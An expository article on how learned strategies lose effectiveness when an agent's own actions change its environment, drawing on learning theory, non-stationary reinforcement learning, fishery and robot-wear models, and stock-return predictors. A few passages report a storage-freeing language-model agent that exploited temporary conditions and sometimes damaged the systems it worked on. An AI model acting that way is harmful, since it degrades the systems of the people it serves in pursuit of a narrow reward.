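# Temporal generalisation when an agent's own actions change its environment

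## Generalising to new cases and generalising to later times

Temporal generalisation means that a learned strategy continues to succeed at times later than the experience that produced it. A strategy, often called a policy, is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation it observes. The environment is everything outside the agent that determines what its actions achieve. Machine learning has a mature theory of how well a rule learned from some cases will do on further cases of the same kind. In its basic form, that theory does not account for time, and it assumes that the agent's actions do not affect its environment.

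*Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026) describes a software agent whose job was to free storage space on a network of Linux systems. The agent, a small language model, wrote and ran code, and only the attempts that gained space went into its later training data. Suppose that such an agent learns to delete cached files. Its developers test the strategy on 100 machines held out of training, and it frees space on 95. They then run it across the whole network every day. A month later the same code frees almost nothing, because it has been deleting the caches faster than they refill.

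The 100 machines were a fair sample of the network that morning, so the score was a good estimate of how well the strategy would work on any other machine at that time. Full caches were a transient condition, meaning a temporary feature of the environment that a strategy relies on. In this case, the caches stopped being full because the strategy was used.

### What a test score promises

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the field as resting on "one simple trick": split the data into a training set and a test set. The reasoning behind the trick is short enough to give in full. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) starts from pairs (X, Y), where X is what a predictor f sees and Y is the right answer, and from a loss function that puts a number on each mistake. The risk of f is its average loss over the whole distribution of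 cases:

R(f) = 𝔼[ loss(f(X), Y) ]

Nobody can compute this, because nobody holds the whole distribution. What people hold is a sample S of n cases, on which they can compute the empirical risk:

R_S(f) = (1/n) × the sum of loss(f(x), y) over the n cases in S

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the function with the smallest R_S(f) from a family of candidates. The difference R(f) − R_S(f) is the generalisation gap. A predictor with a small gap can still be useless. For example, one that always outputs zero has a small gap because it performs about equally badly on old and new cases.

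The training score tends to overstate how good the predictor is, since the procedure picked f for its fit to the training cases. If the developers settle on f before they look at the test cases, and those cases are independent draws from the same distribution, then the test score is an unbiased estimate of R(f). For a loss between 0 and 1 and m test cases, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the chance of an error larger than ε is at most 2·exp(−2mε²). With 1,000 test cases, the chance that the score is off by more than 4.3 percentage points is less than 5%. This guarantee no longer holds if developers compare many predictors on one test set and keep the best, because choosing a predictor by its test score is a form of training on the test set.

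An old argument about the perceptron, which the textbook traces to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, shows where a proof of generalisation uses the fixed distribution. The perceptron is an algorithm that learns a dividing line between two classes by correcting itself whenever a training case falls on the wrong side of the line or too close to it. If some line separates the classes with a margin (a gap on either side), the perceptron makes at most M corrections, where M depends on the width of the margin and the size of the data points but not on how many there are. Suppose the algorithm runs on n training cases and one new case together. Any case that never triggers a correction could be removed without changing the final line, which classifies that case correctly. So the perceptron would misclassify at most M of the n + 1 cases if it were trained without them. Because all the cases come independently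 from one fixed distribution, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, and the chance of a mistake on it is at most the average of M/(n + 1).

This argument depends on new cases being exchangeable with old ones. That assumption fails if the world changes between last month and next month, and collecting more cases from last month does not fix it.

### No time and no impact

*Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control* (Bai, Acharyya and colleagues, 2025) calls the two standard assumptions "no time" (the process generating the data stays the same) and "no impact" (the learner's decisions do not affect that process). Its example is the spam filter of the late 1990s, which relied on both assumptions even though spammers rewrite their messages to get past a filter once it is in use. In the paper's brief history, the statistical theory of 1933 made both assumptions,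 decision theory relaxed "no impact" in the 1950s, and Markov models relaxed "no time". Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring, drops "no impact" almost by definition. But its best-known successes, such as those in board and video games, come from settings where the rules are fixed and the learner can start again as often as it needs.

The "no time" assumption can fail even when the agent doesn't cause the change. Demand varies with the seasons, and suppliers change their prices. A language-model agent may keep notes on how to use its tools, and somebody may then change those tools. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) lists this case, where stored instructions no longer describe valid actions.

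An agent can change the data it sees without changing the world, so the failure of "no impact" needs careful interpretation. A robot that learns to turn left, for example, will see more of what lies to the left. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, warn against treating such a change in the data as evidence that the environment changed, because ordinary learning produces it too. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) illustrates the difference with a robot that earns 10 points for touching a certain object. If a new kind of object appears that the robot should leave alone, the observations have changed but touching the original object is still right ("virtual drift"). If touching the original object now brings a punishment, the same observation calls for a different action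 ("real drift"). Both kinds of drift can hurt a strategy, but only real drift makes previously correct knowledge false.

Wibowo and colleagues also distinguish change that happens between training and deployment from change that continues while the agent is working. The first is comparatively easy to test for. A delivery robot that trained in summer and will work in winter faces one unfamiliar distribution, which its makers can sample. With ongoing change, there is no single later distribution to sample. Passing one such test is also weak evidence that an agent would pass others. Wibowo and colleagues compared three standard learning algorithms in small grid-world experiments, and the ranking depended on which part of the interaction they had altered.

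When the agent itself causes the change, one fixed test set cannot rank candidate policies fairly, however large it is, because each policy produces its own distribution. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) defines a "train-test-deploy gap" between a policy π's expected total reward under the historical distribution P and its expected total reward under P_π, the distribution that results from deploying π. The literature on performative prediction, which studies models that affect what they predict, calls the function from a model to its resulting data distribution the distribution map. The paper adds that stronger policies may cause larger shifts. This is plausible where other people have a reason to respond to the policy, but it is less obvious that a more skilful agent must disturb a purely physical environment more than a clumsy one does.

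Research on changing data has often dropped the assumption of "no time" but kept the assumption of "no impact". Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues note in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* that work on concept drift (change in a stream of data) often assumes that the deployed model does not contribute to the drift.

### A model with the agent inside it

Dodgson and colleagues write the environment's evolution as

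E(t+1) = T(E(t), a(t))

Here E(t) is the complete state of the environment at time t, a(t) is the agent's action, and T is the rule that determines the next state from E(t) and a(t). The agent sees only an observation o(t), which depends on E(t), and its policy uses o(t) to pick a(t). In the storage example, E(t) includes every file on every machine, o(t) is the output of the agent's commands, and a(t) is the code it runs. A strategy's gain depends on E(t) as well as on the strategy itself. Dodgson and colleagues kept an attempt for training if it gained space when it ran, so their filter could not separate lasting strategies from those that exploited a temporary state. They propose measuring the difference with temporal robustness, which is roughly the probability that a strategy still gains something in future states.

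The usual classification of the causes of change in such a model comes from *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020).

Passive non-stationarity is change caused only by outside factors. For example, a taxi-driving agent faces different traffic and demand in the morning rush than at lunchtime, whatever route it takes.

Active non-stationarity is change caused by the agent's own past actions. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that can do its daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors, which lowers the next day's return from both running and walking.

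In hybrid non-stationarity, the environment changes both independently of the agent and in response to its past actions. Chandak and colleagues give the example of healthcare, where public health changes in response to the treatments doctors chose earlier, while hospitals and equipment change over the decades for other reasons.

One way to tell the kinds apart is to ask whether the environment would have changed in the same way if the agent had acted differently. If so, the change is passive. A learner that treats the robot's wear as passive change, like bad weather, will find that running beats walking on any given day, so it will run every day and make the damage worse. Khetarpal and colleagues found that the clear majority of experiments in continual reinforcement learning assumed passive change, although they considered the hybrid case the most representative of many real applications.

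### Whether any environment is truly non-stationary

A reasonable objection to this vocabulary is that if an environment's rules seem to change, the description of its state has left something out. Once the missing part is included, the rules stay the same. For example, a motor follows the same laws as it wears, but the first description of its state omitted wear.

The objection is mathematically correct, and Khetarpal and colleagues give the construction. Suppose the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a depends on the time t. We can define a larger state ŝ = (s, t). The probability of moving from ŝ to ŝ′ after a no longer changes with time, because the time is now part of ŝ. If the agent observes s but not t, the result is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model with fixed rules and a partly hidden state.

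Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, show that whether a bandit problem counts as changing over time can depend on how it is described. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and collects that option's reward. In their example, option 1 always gives a reward with probability 0.8. Before each round, a hidden fair coin flip determines whether option 2 is certain to give a reward or certain to give none. No agent could detect a difference between a description that includes the coin and one that omits it, but option 2's chance of giving a reward keeps changing in the first and is always 0.5 in the second.

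Now suppose the coin is flipped again in each round only with probability q, and otherwise stays as it is. A winning streak on option 2 is a good reason to keep choosing it when q is small, but gives no information about the next round when q is 1. An oracle who could see the coin would earn an average of 0.9 per round for any q. At q = 1, no agent that can't see the coin can average more than 0.8, so even a perfect agent falls 0.1 per round short of the oracle. Liu and colleagues conclude that a definition of non-stationarity should rest on what agents can experience and not on a hidden sequence of payoff distributions. The example also suggests that it is more useful to ask whether things learned at one time are still worth knowing later than to ask whether the environment "really" changes.

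Chandak and colleagues accept the larger state but dispute its usefulness. An agent's whole history can be treated as a single episode in what they call a "mega" POMDP, but methods for evaluating a strategy need some form of repetition. Some assume that the experimenter can reset the environment and sample many histories from the same starting conditions. Others work from one long history, but they assume ergodicity, which implies that every state can always recur, and the existing versions also assume that the agent sees the true state. Public health has one history, and nobody can reset it or revisit past years. Once time is part of the state, each state occurs exactly once, so even though the rules are fixed, there are no data on how they apply to the states that matter for next month, which have not occurred yet.

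This seems right, although strictly it concerns revisiting, not changing laws. *Poincaré Meets Bellman* (2025) separates the two. A process can have constant statistics and still be non-ergodic. For example, if a hidden random draw at the start settles which of two machines a worker will use for life, that worker's records will never describe the other machine. An agent can also fail to learn something because it never takes the action that would reveal it. Either problem can make a learner fail in an environment that everyone would call stationary. Some of the confusion comes from the word "stationary". In probability theory, a hidden state that keeps changing still counts as stationary if its statistics look the same from every starting date. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) points out this clash of usage.

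The enlarged state does help when conditions recur. Bai and colleagues placed an agent on a track of seven cells with two patches of reward. Each patch refilled every ten steps, out of phase with the other, and then decayed. Three standard reinforcement learning algorithms never learned the best strategy, however long they ran. Given the time as an input, all three learned it, though orders of magnitude more slowly than the method Bai and colleagues had designed for the purpose. Each phase of the schedule recurred hundreds of times, regardless of what the agent did. An agent that has permanently emptied a network's caches cannot observe them full again.

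Where conditions do not recur, something else must stay constant, because a learner cannot learn from an environment that changes arbitrarily. Chandak and colleagues assume that the way a strategy's performance changes is fixed, so its past performance and the strategy in use are enough to predict its next performance. They note that this assumption fails for a motor that degrades with no visible effect until it breaks.

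Dodgson and colleagues are closer to the objector than their wording suggests. They call their environment non-stationary because E(t+1) differs from E(t), but they also state that it evolves "according to fixed dynamics", so the state changes while T stays the same. Reinforcement learning researchers would usually call this a stationary environment with a changing state. Strategies can still become less effective in it, because the state moves away from the conditions they exploited. Their experiment also had resets, which public health lacks. When the agent had taken all the space it could, or had damaged the system of containers (effectively isolated virtual machines) so badly that nothing worked, the software generated a new system. A strategy that wrecked one system could therefore start again on the next.

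## Defining what it means for a strategy to stay effective

In the experiment by Dodgson and colleagues, an agent that wrecked one system got a new one to work on. If the future that matters is the next hour on the old system, its strategy failed. If it is the next hundred systems, the strategy may have done well. Their formula for temporal robustness turns lasting success into a number, but the number depends on choices of this kind:

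R_temporal(y, t) = 𝔼[ 1[ΔR(y, E(t′)) > 0] ], with E(t′) ~ p( · | E(t), t′ > t)

Here y is the strategy (in the paper's experiment, a piece of code) and t is the present. E(t′) is the state of the environment at some later time t′, and p is the probability distribution of E(t′) given the present state E(t). ΔR(y, E(t′)) is the storage space the agent would gain by running y in that later state, and it can be negative. The indicator 1[…] equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. 𝔼 is the average over future states, weighted by their probability.

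R_temporal is an average of values that are each 0 or 1, so it equals the expected share of future states in which the strategy would still gain something. It ranges from 0, for a strategy that will never work again, to 1, for a strategy that will always work.

The filter that chose the agent's training data applied the same indicator only to the present state, so it could not pick out the strategies that would last. If two strategies are both certain to work today, seeing them work today is no evidence about which will work next month. That evidence has to come from runs at other dates, or from knowing what the gain depends on. Repeating the filter over many rounds helps a little, because a strategy that has stopped working produces no new successes to train on.

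Dodgson and colleagues use the formula to explain their results, but they report no values of it for any strategy.

The phrase "temporal robustness" also has an older, unrelated meaning in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what a robot's trajectory must do and when. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines it as the largest shift in time that a trajectory can undergo while still satisfying (or still violating) its specification. If a robot must be in the loading bay at noon and its plan puts it there from 11:55 to 12:10, it can run up to five minutes late or ten minutes early. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) contrasts this with spatial robustness, the margin by which the trajectory meets a threshold such as a maximum distance from a router.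 Neither measure concerns whether the environment will change.

### Two ways of freeing space

Suppose a storage agent has two strategies and must pick one to try at every step. It can clear its six caches, each of which frees 5 GB and never refills. Or it can compress a log file, which frees 1 GB but works only every second step because the log needs time to grow again. Both strategies work at step 1, so the filter would pass both, and a developer who ranked them by that first gain would choose the caches.

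| Measure | Clearing caches | Compressing the log |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps with a gain, over 10 steps | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Share of steps with a gain, over 20 steps | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total space freed over 20 steps | 30 GB | 10 GB |
| First step with no gain | step 7 | step 2 |
| Share of steps at which it would work, if the agent never uses it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

These figures are all correct. They differ because the formula does not specify how much weight to give each future time, whether the size of the gain matters, or what the agent does in the meantime.

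The formula requires t′ to come after t but does not specify how likely each later time is. If the next N steps count equally, clearing caches scores 6/N once N reaches 6, while the log's score stays at about 0.5, so the two scores are equal at 12 steps. Equal weights also require a finite N, because infinitely many equal positive weights cannot add up to one.

Resets also change the result. If the software replaces the system every 10 steps, and each new system has six full caches, then clearing caches scores 0.6 over 20, 100 or 1,000 steps. That score is fair for an agent that will run in such software, but a test of a strategy meant for one real network should leave the resets out.

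The indicator does not measure the size of the effect, so a gain of one byte counts the same as a gain of 5 GB. Over 20 steps the log scores better but frees a third as much space, and it would need about 60 steps to catch up. The indicator also counts every failure as 0, whether the run gains nothing or destroys the only backup.

Ignoring the size of gains has some merit, because a strategy that finds 500 GB once and never works again would rank first by total gain for a very long time. One compromise is to count a step as a success only if the gain reaches a useful minimum. If the agent needs 2 GB per step, the log strategy scores 0 over any period.

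The formula also leaves out the value of information. The agents in the experiment came to write code that was likely to fail, apparently because the error messages helped with the next attempt. Such an attempt scores 0 however much it helps. Dodgson and colleagues have a separate formula for the value of an attempt, which is its immediate gain plus the expected improvement in later gains from training on it. That formula includes the size of gains, but it measures how useful an attempt is as training data, not how long a strategy will last.

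### Which strategy the agent uses in the meantime

This is the most serious of the three omissions when the agent's own actions drive the change. The distribution p depends only on the present state E(t), but in Dodgson and colleagues' model the next state also depends on the agent's action. So there is no single distribution p to average over until someone specifies what the agent will do between t and t′.

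In the example, cache clearing scores 0.3 if the agent clears a cache whenever it can. If the agent leaves the caches alone, they stay full and the score is 1.0. The score of 1.0 is right for an emergency measure kept for when the disk fills up, and 0.3 is right for a daily routine. If the agent clears a cache on odd steps and compresses the log on even steps, the caches last until step 11 and cache clearing scores 0.55. This combination frees 40 GB in 20 steps, more than either strategy frees alone.

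The problem disappears when change is purely passive, because the future states are the same whatever the agent does. For example, a meteorologist can score a forecasting method without considering who will use it.

Chandak and colleagues write π for the policy being scored and π′ for the policy in use, which may differ from π.

Their robot, which can walk or run to its daily task, shows why this matters. Suppose each day of running lowers the next day's return from both walking and running by 10%. After ten days of running, the return from walking has dropped from 8 to about 2.8. Walking doesn't lower future returns, so if the robot walked from then on, its return would stay at 2.8. But someone who fitted a trend to those ten days would conclude that walking was in steep decline, because the data only show how the return from walking falls while the robot runs.

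Chandak and colleagues aim to estimate the expected total return of π over the next L episodes if the agent uses π throughout, given everything observed so far. This settles all three questions, since the L episodes count equally, the size of the return matters, and the agent uses the policy being evaluated. For someone about to deploy a strategy full-time, this measure seems a better default than R_temporal. To compare two strategies this way, an evaluator must consider the separate future that each would produce. Policy regret is based on the same idea. It measures loss relative to the best fixed choice, taking into account how the environment would have responded to that choice.

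### Weighted future loss

*Prospective Learning* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed distribution of standard learning theory with a process that unfolds over time. At time t, the learner uses the data seen so far to output a sequence of predictors, one for each future time step. The prospective loss of that sequence is its average loss over the next τ steps as τ grows without limit, and its prospective risk is the expected value of that loss, given the data up to t.

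A long-run average ignores any finite stretch, so six good steps don't affect it. Clearing caches has a long-run success rate of 0, and compressing the log has a rate of 0.5. This measure suits a system meant to run indefinitely, but it can also make a problem look hopeless when it isn't.

De Silva and colleagues give an example in which a value of 0 or 1 stays the same at each step with probability 0.1 and otherwise flips. The best possible prediction accuracy is 90% one step ahead and 82% two steps ahead, and it keeps falling towards 50%. Over an infinite future, nearly all predictions are about distant steps, so the lowest possible prospective risk is 0.5, the same as guessing. If each step instead counts 0.9 times as much as the step before it, the lowest possible risk is 0.357.

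Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Learning in Retrospect*, put the weights into the definition itself:

R_t(h) = 𝔼[ Σ_{s>t} w(s − t) · loss(h(x_s), y_s) | data up to t ]

The sum runs over all future times s, and w(i) is the weight on the loss i steps ahead. The weights are never negative, never increase with i, and add up to one. If the loss is 0 when a strategy gains space and 1 when it doesn't, one minus this risk is temporal robustness with its time weights made explicit.

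A common choice is w(i) = (1 − γ)γ^(i−1), where γ is a number between 0 and 1. One can read γ as the chance, after each step, that the system will still be in use for another. Cache clearing then scores 1 − γ⁶ and the log scores 1/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.8 cache clearing scores higher, 0.74 to 0.56. At γ = 0.9 the log scores higher, 0.53 to 0.47. The expected period of use at γ = 0.9 is 10 steps, yet cache clearing scored higher over exactly 10 steps. The average period of use therefore isn't enough to rank the two strategies, because a small chance of very long use favours the log.

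The weights should come from a plan for how long the system will be in use. The rule that they never increase excludes some ordinary cases, such as a backup strategy that will matter only next winter.

Another advantage of prospective risk is that it applies to a schedule as easily as to a fixed rule. In another of De Silva and colleagues' examples, the right answer is 1 with probability 0.2 at odd times and 0.8 at even times. Any fixed answer is wrong half the time, while answering 0 at odd times and 1 at even times is wrong only 20% of the time. A developer who scored "always 0" and "always 1" separately would find both no better than guessing and miss the alternating strategy.

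De Silva and colleagues allow predictions to affect later data, but their formula does not show that dependence. In their paper on prospective learning with control, Bai and colleagues mark every future position and reward with the hypothesis h that led to it, so their notation can represent a different future for each hypothesis. Their foraging experiment included only part of this dependence, since the agent could not affect when the rewards arrived.

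An average can also hide whether failures are temporary or permanent. A strategy that fails every second step has a long-run risk of 0.5, and so does one with an equal chance of working forever or never working again. De Silva and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that expected loss may not be enough where people balance value against risk, as in managing a portfolio.

### Time to first failure

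For some systems, only the first failure matters. In *Metastable Walking Machines*, Byl and Tedrake (2009) studied simplified walking robots on rough ground whose slope varies randomly from step to step. On many kinds of random terrain, such a robot is certain to fall eventually. Under a strict definition, none of these robots is stable, which is little help to an engineer comparing one that falls after ten steps with one that falls after half a million.

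Their measure is the expected number of steps before the robot falls. They treat "fallen" as a state that the robot can enter but never leave. If m_i is the expected number of steps from state i, and T_ij is the probability of moving from state i to state j in one step, then m is 0 for the fallen state, and for every other state

m_i = 1 + Σ_j T_ij · m_j, summing over the states j in which the robot is still up

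The expected number of steps until the robot falls, m, is one plus the expected number remaining from the state it lands in. If the chance of falling is the same number q at every step, the equation reduces to m = 1 + (1 − q)m, so m = 1/q. Byl and Tedrake calculated a mean of about 643,600 steps for a rimless wheel with eight spokes, rolling down a slope that averaged 8 degrees with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. The starting speed hardly mattered, because its effect on the wheel's motion soon faded. Their two-legged walker was much more sensitive to how it started.

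If the chance of falling is constant, about 63% of runs end before the mean time to a fall, because a few very long runs raise the mean. Byl and Tedrake's terrain also never wears out, since each new slope comes from the same distribution. To apply the method to a strategy that uses up a resource it depends on, the state would have to include how much of that resource remains.

Time to first failure is a good measure when failure ends the run, as with a fall or bankruptcy. It is a poor measure for the log strategy, which stops working at step 2 but works again at step 3. If an agent can recover or learn a replacement strategy, how long the interruption lasts may matter more than when it starts. Wibowo and colleagues report the immediate drop in performance after a change separately from the adaptation that follows, and their adaptation score includes recovery time and the amount of performance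 regained.

How long an agent lasts can also be a poor guide to how much it achieves. In *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents ran a simulated supermarket for up to 180 days, starting with 30,000 and paying 600 a day in rent. In the runs the paper compares, Kimi-K2.6 kept the shop open for 130 days and ended with a net worth of 792, while Qwen3.5 lasted only 71 days but ended with 1,183. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both lasted the full 180 days but finished with less than they started with, at 24,351 and 10,121. A hand-written policy with access to hidden simulator data reached 131,510. These are single runs, which Zhang and colleagues chose mainly for how long they lasted, so they are weak evidence of which model is better in general, but they do show that survival and profit can rank agents differently.

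One way to combine the two is to total another quantity up to the first failure. *First Passage Value* (2014) generalises the walking-robot measure from the number of steps to any value of interest, and covers the variability of that value as well as its mean. By this measure, clearing caches yields 30 GB before its first failure and compressing the log yields 1 GB.

A run that is still going when observation ends has no recorded time to failure. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) measured how many simulated days passed before the operator of a vending machine stopped making sales. GPT-4o mini averaged 71 days and a human volunteer lasted 67. But the model's sales stopped, on average, 73% of the way through its runs, while the human was still selling when a five-hour session ended. The human's result is therefore "at least 67 days", and the comparison is no evidence that the model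 would last longer. Statisticians call such a result censored. The two 180-day runs in the supermarket test are also censored.

### The worst of a set of futures

Every measure so far requires probabilities, and sometimes nobody has good estimates of them. The alternative is to list the futures that seem possible and score a strategy by its worst result across them.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system administrator schedules an automatic cache cleaner before the storage agent starts. Clearing caches would still free 28.5 GB on average over 20 steps, compared with 10 GB from the log. But if the administrator does schedule the cleaner, clearing caches frees nothing, while the log still frees 10 GB. It is sensible to compare the strategies by their average if having no space available would only slow the machine for a day, and by their worst case if it would stop a hospital's records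 system.

The obvious weakness is that a long enough list of futures makes every strategy worthless. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, control this by limiting how fast the environment can change. Their agent knows the current rules of its environment but not how they will evolve. They define the worst-case value of a policy π as

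V(π) = min 𝔼[ Σ_{i≥t} γ^(i−t) · R_i(s_i, a_i) ]

where R_i is the expected reward at time i for taking action a_i in state s_i, γ again makes later rewards count for less, and the minimum is over every evolution that stays within the speed limit. One bound applies to the rewards and another to the probabilities of moving between states. Lecarpentier and Rachelson recommend the approach for avoiding catastrophic states that an agent can't leave.

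Suppose the log's yield starts at 1 GB and can fall by at most 0.05 GB per step. The ten successful compressions in 20 steps then free at least 1 GB, 0.9 GB, 0.8 GB and so on down to 0.1 GB, for a total of at least 5.5 GB (ignoring γ). This guarantee holds only if the yield never falls faster than the limit. An automatic cleaner that starts overnight is an abrupt change, which a model that permits only gradual change rules out by assumption.

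Speed limits are also awkward to apply to changes the agent itself causes. If the model's state includes the number of full caches, ordinary planning accounts for each one the agent clears. If the state omits that number, the gain from clearing a cache drops from 5 GB to nothing in a single step, much faster than any limit based on slow outside change would allow.

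## How using a strategy can wear it out

An agent that frees 5 GB by clearing a cache gains nothing by immediately clearing it again. Many strategies lose their value more gradually, and some work perfectly until they suddenly fail. Using a strategy can exhaust a resource it depends on, damage the agent's tools or surroundings, or lead other people and agents to change their behaviour. The remedy depends on the cause. Pausing lets some resources refill, but it does not repair a worn motor, and competitors rarely forget what they have learned. Any of these causes can reduce a strategy's gains, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

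### A resource runs out

Suppose a network's caches hold 30 GB when full and refill at 1 GB a day. An agent that clears them daily frees 30 GB on the first day and 1 GB on each day after that, a drop of 97%. An agent that clears them every 30 days frees 30 GB each time. By day 91, both have freed 120 GB, so the drop did not put the first agent behind. Its gains fell because the first clearing removed a month's buildup and each later one removed only a day's. But a test on day 1 would have overstated the lasting daily gain by a factor of 30.

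Using a strategy does real harm when the resource it draws on refills at a rate that depends on how much is left. In a textbook model of a fishery, a stock of S tonnes grows each season by 0.2 × S × (1 − S/100) tonnes. Growth is zero at 100 tonnes, the most the water can support, and peaks at 5 tonnes a season when S is 50. Starting from a full stock, a fleet can catch 5 tonnes every season forever. If it catches 6, it gets 51 full catches, and in season 52 fewer than 3 tonnes of fish are left.

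All 51 catches were the same size, so the catch record contains no warning, even though the stock had halved after 25 seasons. A real fleet would probably have to search longer for each tonne as fish became scarce, so hours at sea per tonne would be a better warning than the catch. When a strategy depends on a resource it uses up, it is worth measuring the resource as well as the gains.

Depletion is recognisable because the loss depends on how much the agent has taken, not on the date. If the agent leaves the caches alone for a month, they fill up again. Bandit researchers call a loss that comes only with use "rested decay" and a loss that comes with time "restless decay". Strategies that draw on a different resource keep their value. Compressing a log, for example, frees as much space when the caches are empty as when they are full.

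### The agent damages its tools

The robot that Chandak and colleagues describe earns 8 a day by walking to its task or 10 by running, and each run lowers every later return from both. They leave the size of the loss open, so suppose it is 1% per run. A robot that always runs earns 10 on day 1, 9.90 on day 2 and 10 × 0.99^(n−1) on day n. Its total after n days is

10 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99^(n−1)) = 1000 × (1 − 0.99^n)

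A robot that always walks has earned 8n by then.

| Day | Running, that day | Walking, that day, with the same worn motors | Total from always running | Total from always walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 8.00 | 10.0 | 8 |
| 23 | 8.02 | 6.41 | 206.4 | 184 |
| 24 | 7.94 | 6.35 | 214.3 | 192 |
| 47 | 6.30 | 5.04 | 376.5 | 376 |
| 48 | 6.24 | 4.99 | 382.7 | 384 |
| 100 | 3.70 | 2.96 | 634.0 | 800 |

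Every day, running earns a quarter more than walking would with motors in the same condition. But from day 24 the running robot earns less per day than a robot that has always walked, and from day 48 it has also earned less in total. Switching to walking on day 48 does not undo the loss, because walking with motors worn by 47 runs earns 4.99 a day instead of 8.

A three-week trial would favour running, which is the right choice for a robot that its owner will scrap after three weeks. With fresh motors, running adds 2 to today's return but reduces everything the robot earns afterwards by 1%, so it is worthwhile only if those later earnings would be less than 200. Wear reduces this gain and loss in the same proportion, so how worn the motors are doesn't affect the choice. For a robot with 100 days of work ahead, the best schedule is to walk for 77 days and run for the last 23. This earns 822,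 against 800 for walking throughout and 634 for running throughout. If every day has the same chance of being the robot's last, running is better only when the robot's expected working life is under 26 days.

A learner that compares the two options day by day will not find this schedule. Policy regret, unlike such a comparison, includes the wear.

Damage also affects strategies the agent has not been using. The return from walking falls while the robot runs, whereas emptying the caches does not affect log compression. Rest doesn't help, but new equipment does. A second robot with fresh motors would still earn 10 from running on the same day in the same place. For a software agent, the equivalent test is to run the old strategy on a fresh copy of the system. Past records are a poorer guide if the robot mostly ran, and Chandak and colleagues designed their estimation method, OPEN, to correct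 for that.

### Other people adapt

The economist Robert Lucas gave the classic account of this problem in 1976, in a criticism of the models governments used to choose economic policy. Economists had estimated from past data how spending, investment and employment responded to conditions, and they used these estimates to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas pointed out that these responses were people's decisions, which depended partly on what they expected the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, which changes the responses. A relation that fits the old data perfectly may therefore fail under the new policy.

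The standard example is inflation and unemployment. In several countries, years of high inflation had been years of low unemployment, so it seemed that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. One explanation of the pattern is that unexpected inflation makes hiring look more profitable than it is. If a government raises inflation on purpose year after year, workers and firms come to expect it and build it into wages, and the extra jobs disappear.

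In the model E(t+1) = T(E(t), a(t)), the mistake is to treat other people's habits as a fixed part of T when those habits depend on the agent's policy. How far and how fast people will adapt in a given case can't be derived from Lucas's argument and has to be measured. Some people never notice the policy, and others have no reason to care about it.

### What happened to published stock-market signals

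Share prices provide a long record of strategies that other people could learn about. Finance researchers have published many predictors, which are company characteristics, such as size or recent share returns, that are related to later returns. To measure a predictor, they typically buy the shares with high predicted returns, sell short those with low predicted returns (borrow and sell them, to profit if the price falls), and record the difference in return between the two groups. If enough investors do the same, they push up the price of the shares with high predicted returns, and later buyers earn less.

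McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, compared the returns of 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 studies in the years each study covered, in the gap between the end of its data and its publication (56 months on average), and after publication, up to 2013. The average return in the years the studies covered was 0.582% a month. In a regression that allowed for differences between predictors, it was 26% lower in the gap and 58% lower after publication.

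McLean and Pontiff use the gap between the end of the original data and publication to separate the effect of luck from the effect of publication. Researchers publish predictors that did well in their data, and some of those did well by luck. The lucky predictors' returns should fall as soon as the original data end, even if nobody has read the study. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% fall during the gap as an upper limit on this effect, because some traders may have seen a draft by then. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the publication and traded on it.

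They also looked for signs of trading by those investors. After publication, trading volume rose in the shares concerned, and short selling shifted further towards shares with low predicted returns. A newly published predictor's returns began to move more closely with those of other published predictors, and less closely with those of unpublished ones. Predictors' returns held up better among shares that are risky or hard to trade, where fewer investors can compete. Returns also fell furthest for the predictors whose original returns were highest, but this is weaker evidence because luck would produce the same pattern.

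Changes of this kind are the sign of adaptation. Other people start to behave differently, in a direction that would remove the gain.

Later work makes the 32 points harder to interpret. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) compared 173 published predictors with ones mined from about 29,000 mechanically generated accounting ratios. It matched each published predictor with the ratios that had predicted returns over the same years with a t-statistic above 2, a common threshold for statistical significance. After those years, the published predictors kept about 52% of their original return and the mined ones about 50%, and the two groups declined at much the same pace.

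Luck cannot explain all of this. When Chen and colleagues applied the same procedure to portfolios based on the letters in companies' ticker symbols, the later returns were about zero. The accounting ratios therefore reflected a real pattern, which then weakened by about half even without a journal article about each ratio.

If the mined ratios are a fair comparison group, publishing a particular predictor makes almost no difference to its decline. But the comparison may not be fair, because the strongest mined ratios concern the same themes as the published research, such as investment, share issues and inventories. Investors who trade on a published predictor could remove the gain from similar unpublished ratios too, in which case publication would have affected both groups.

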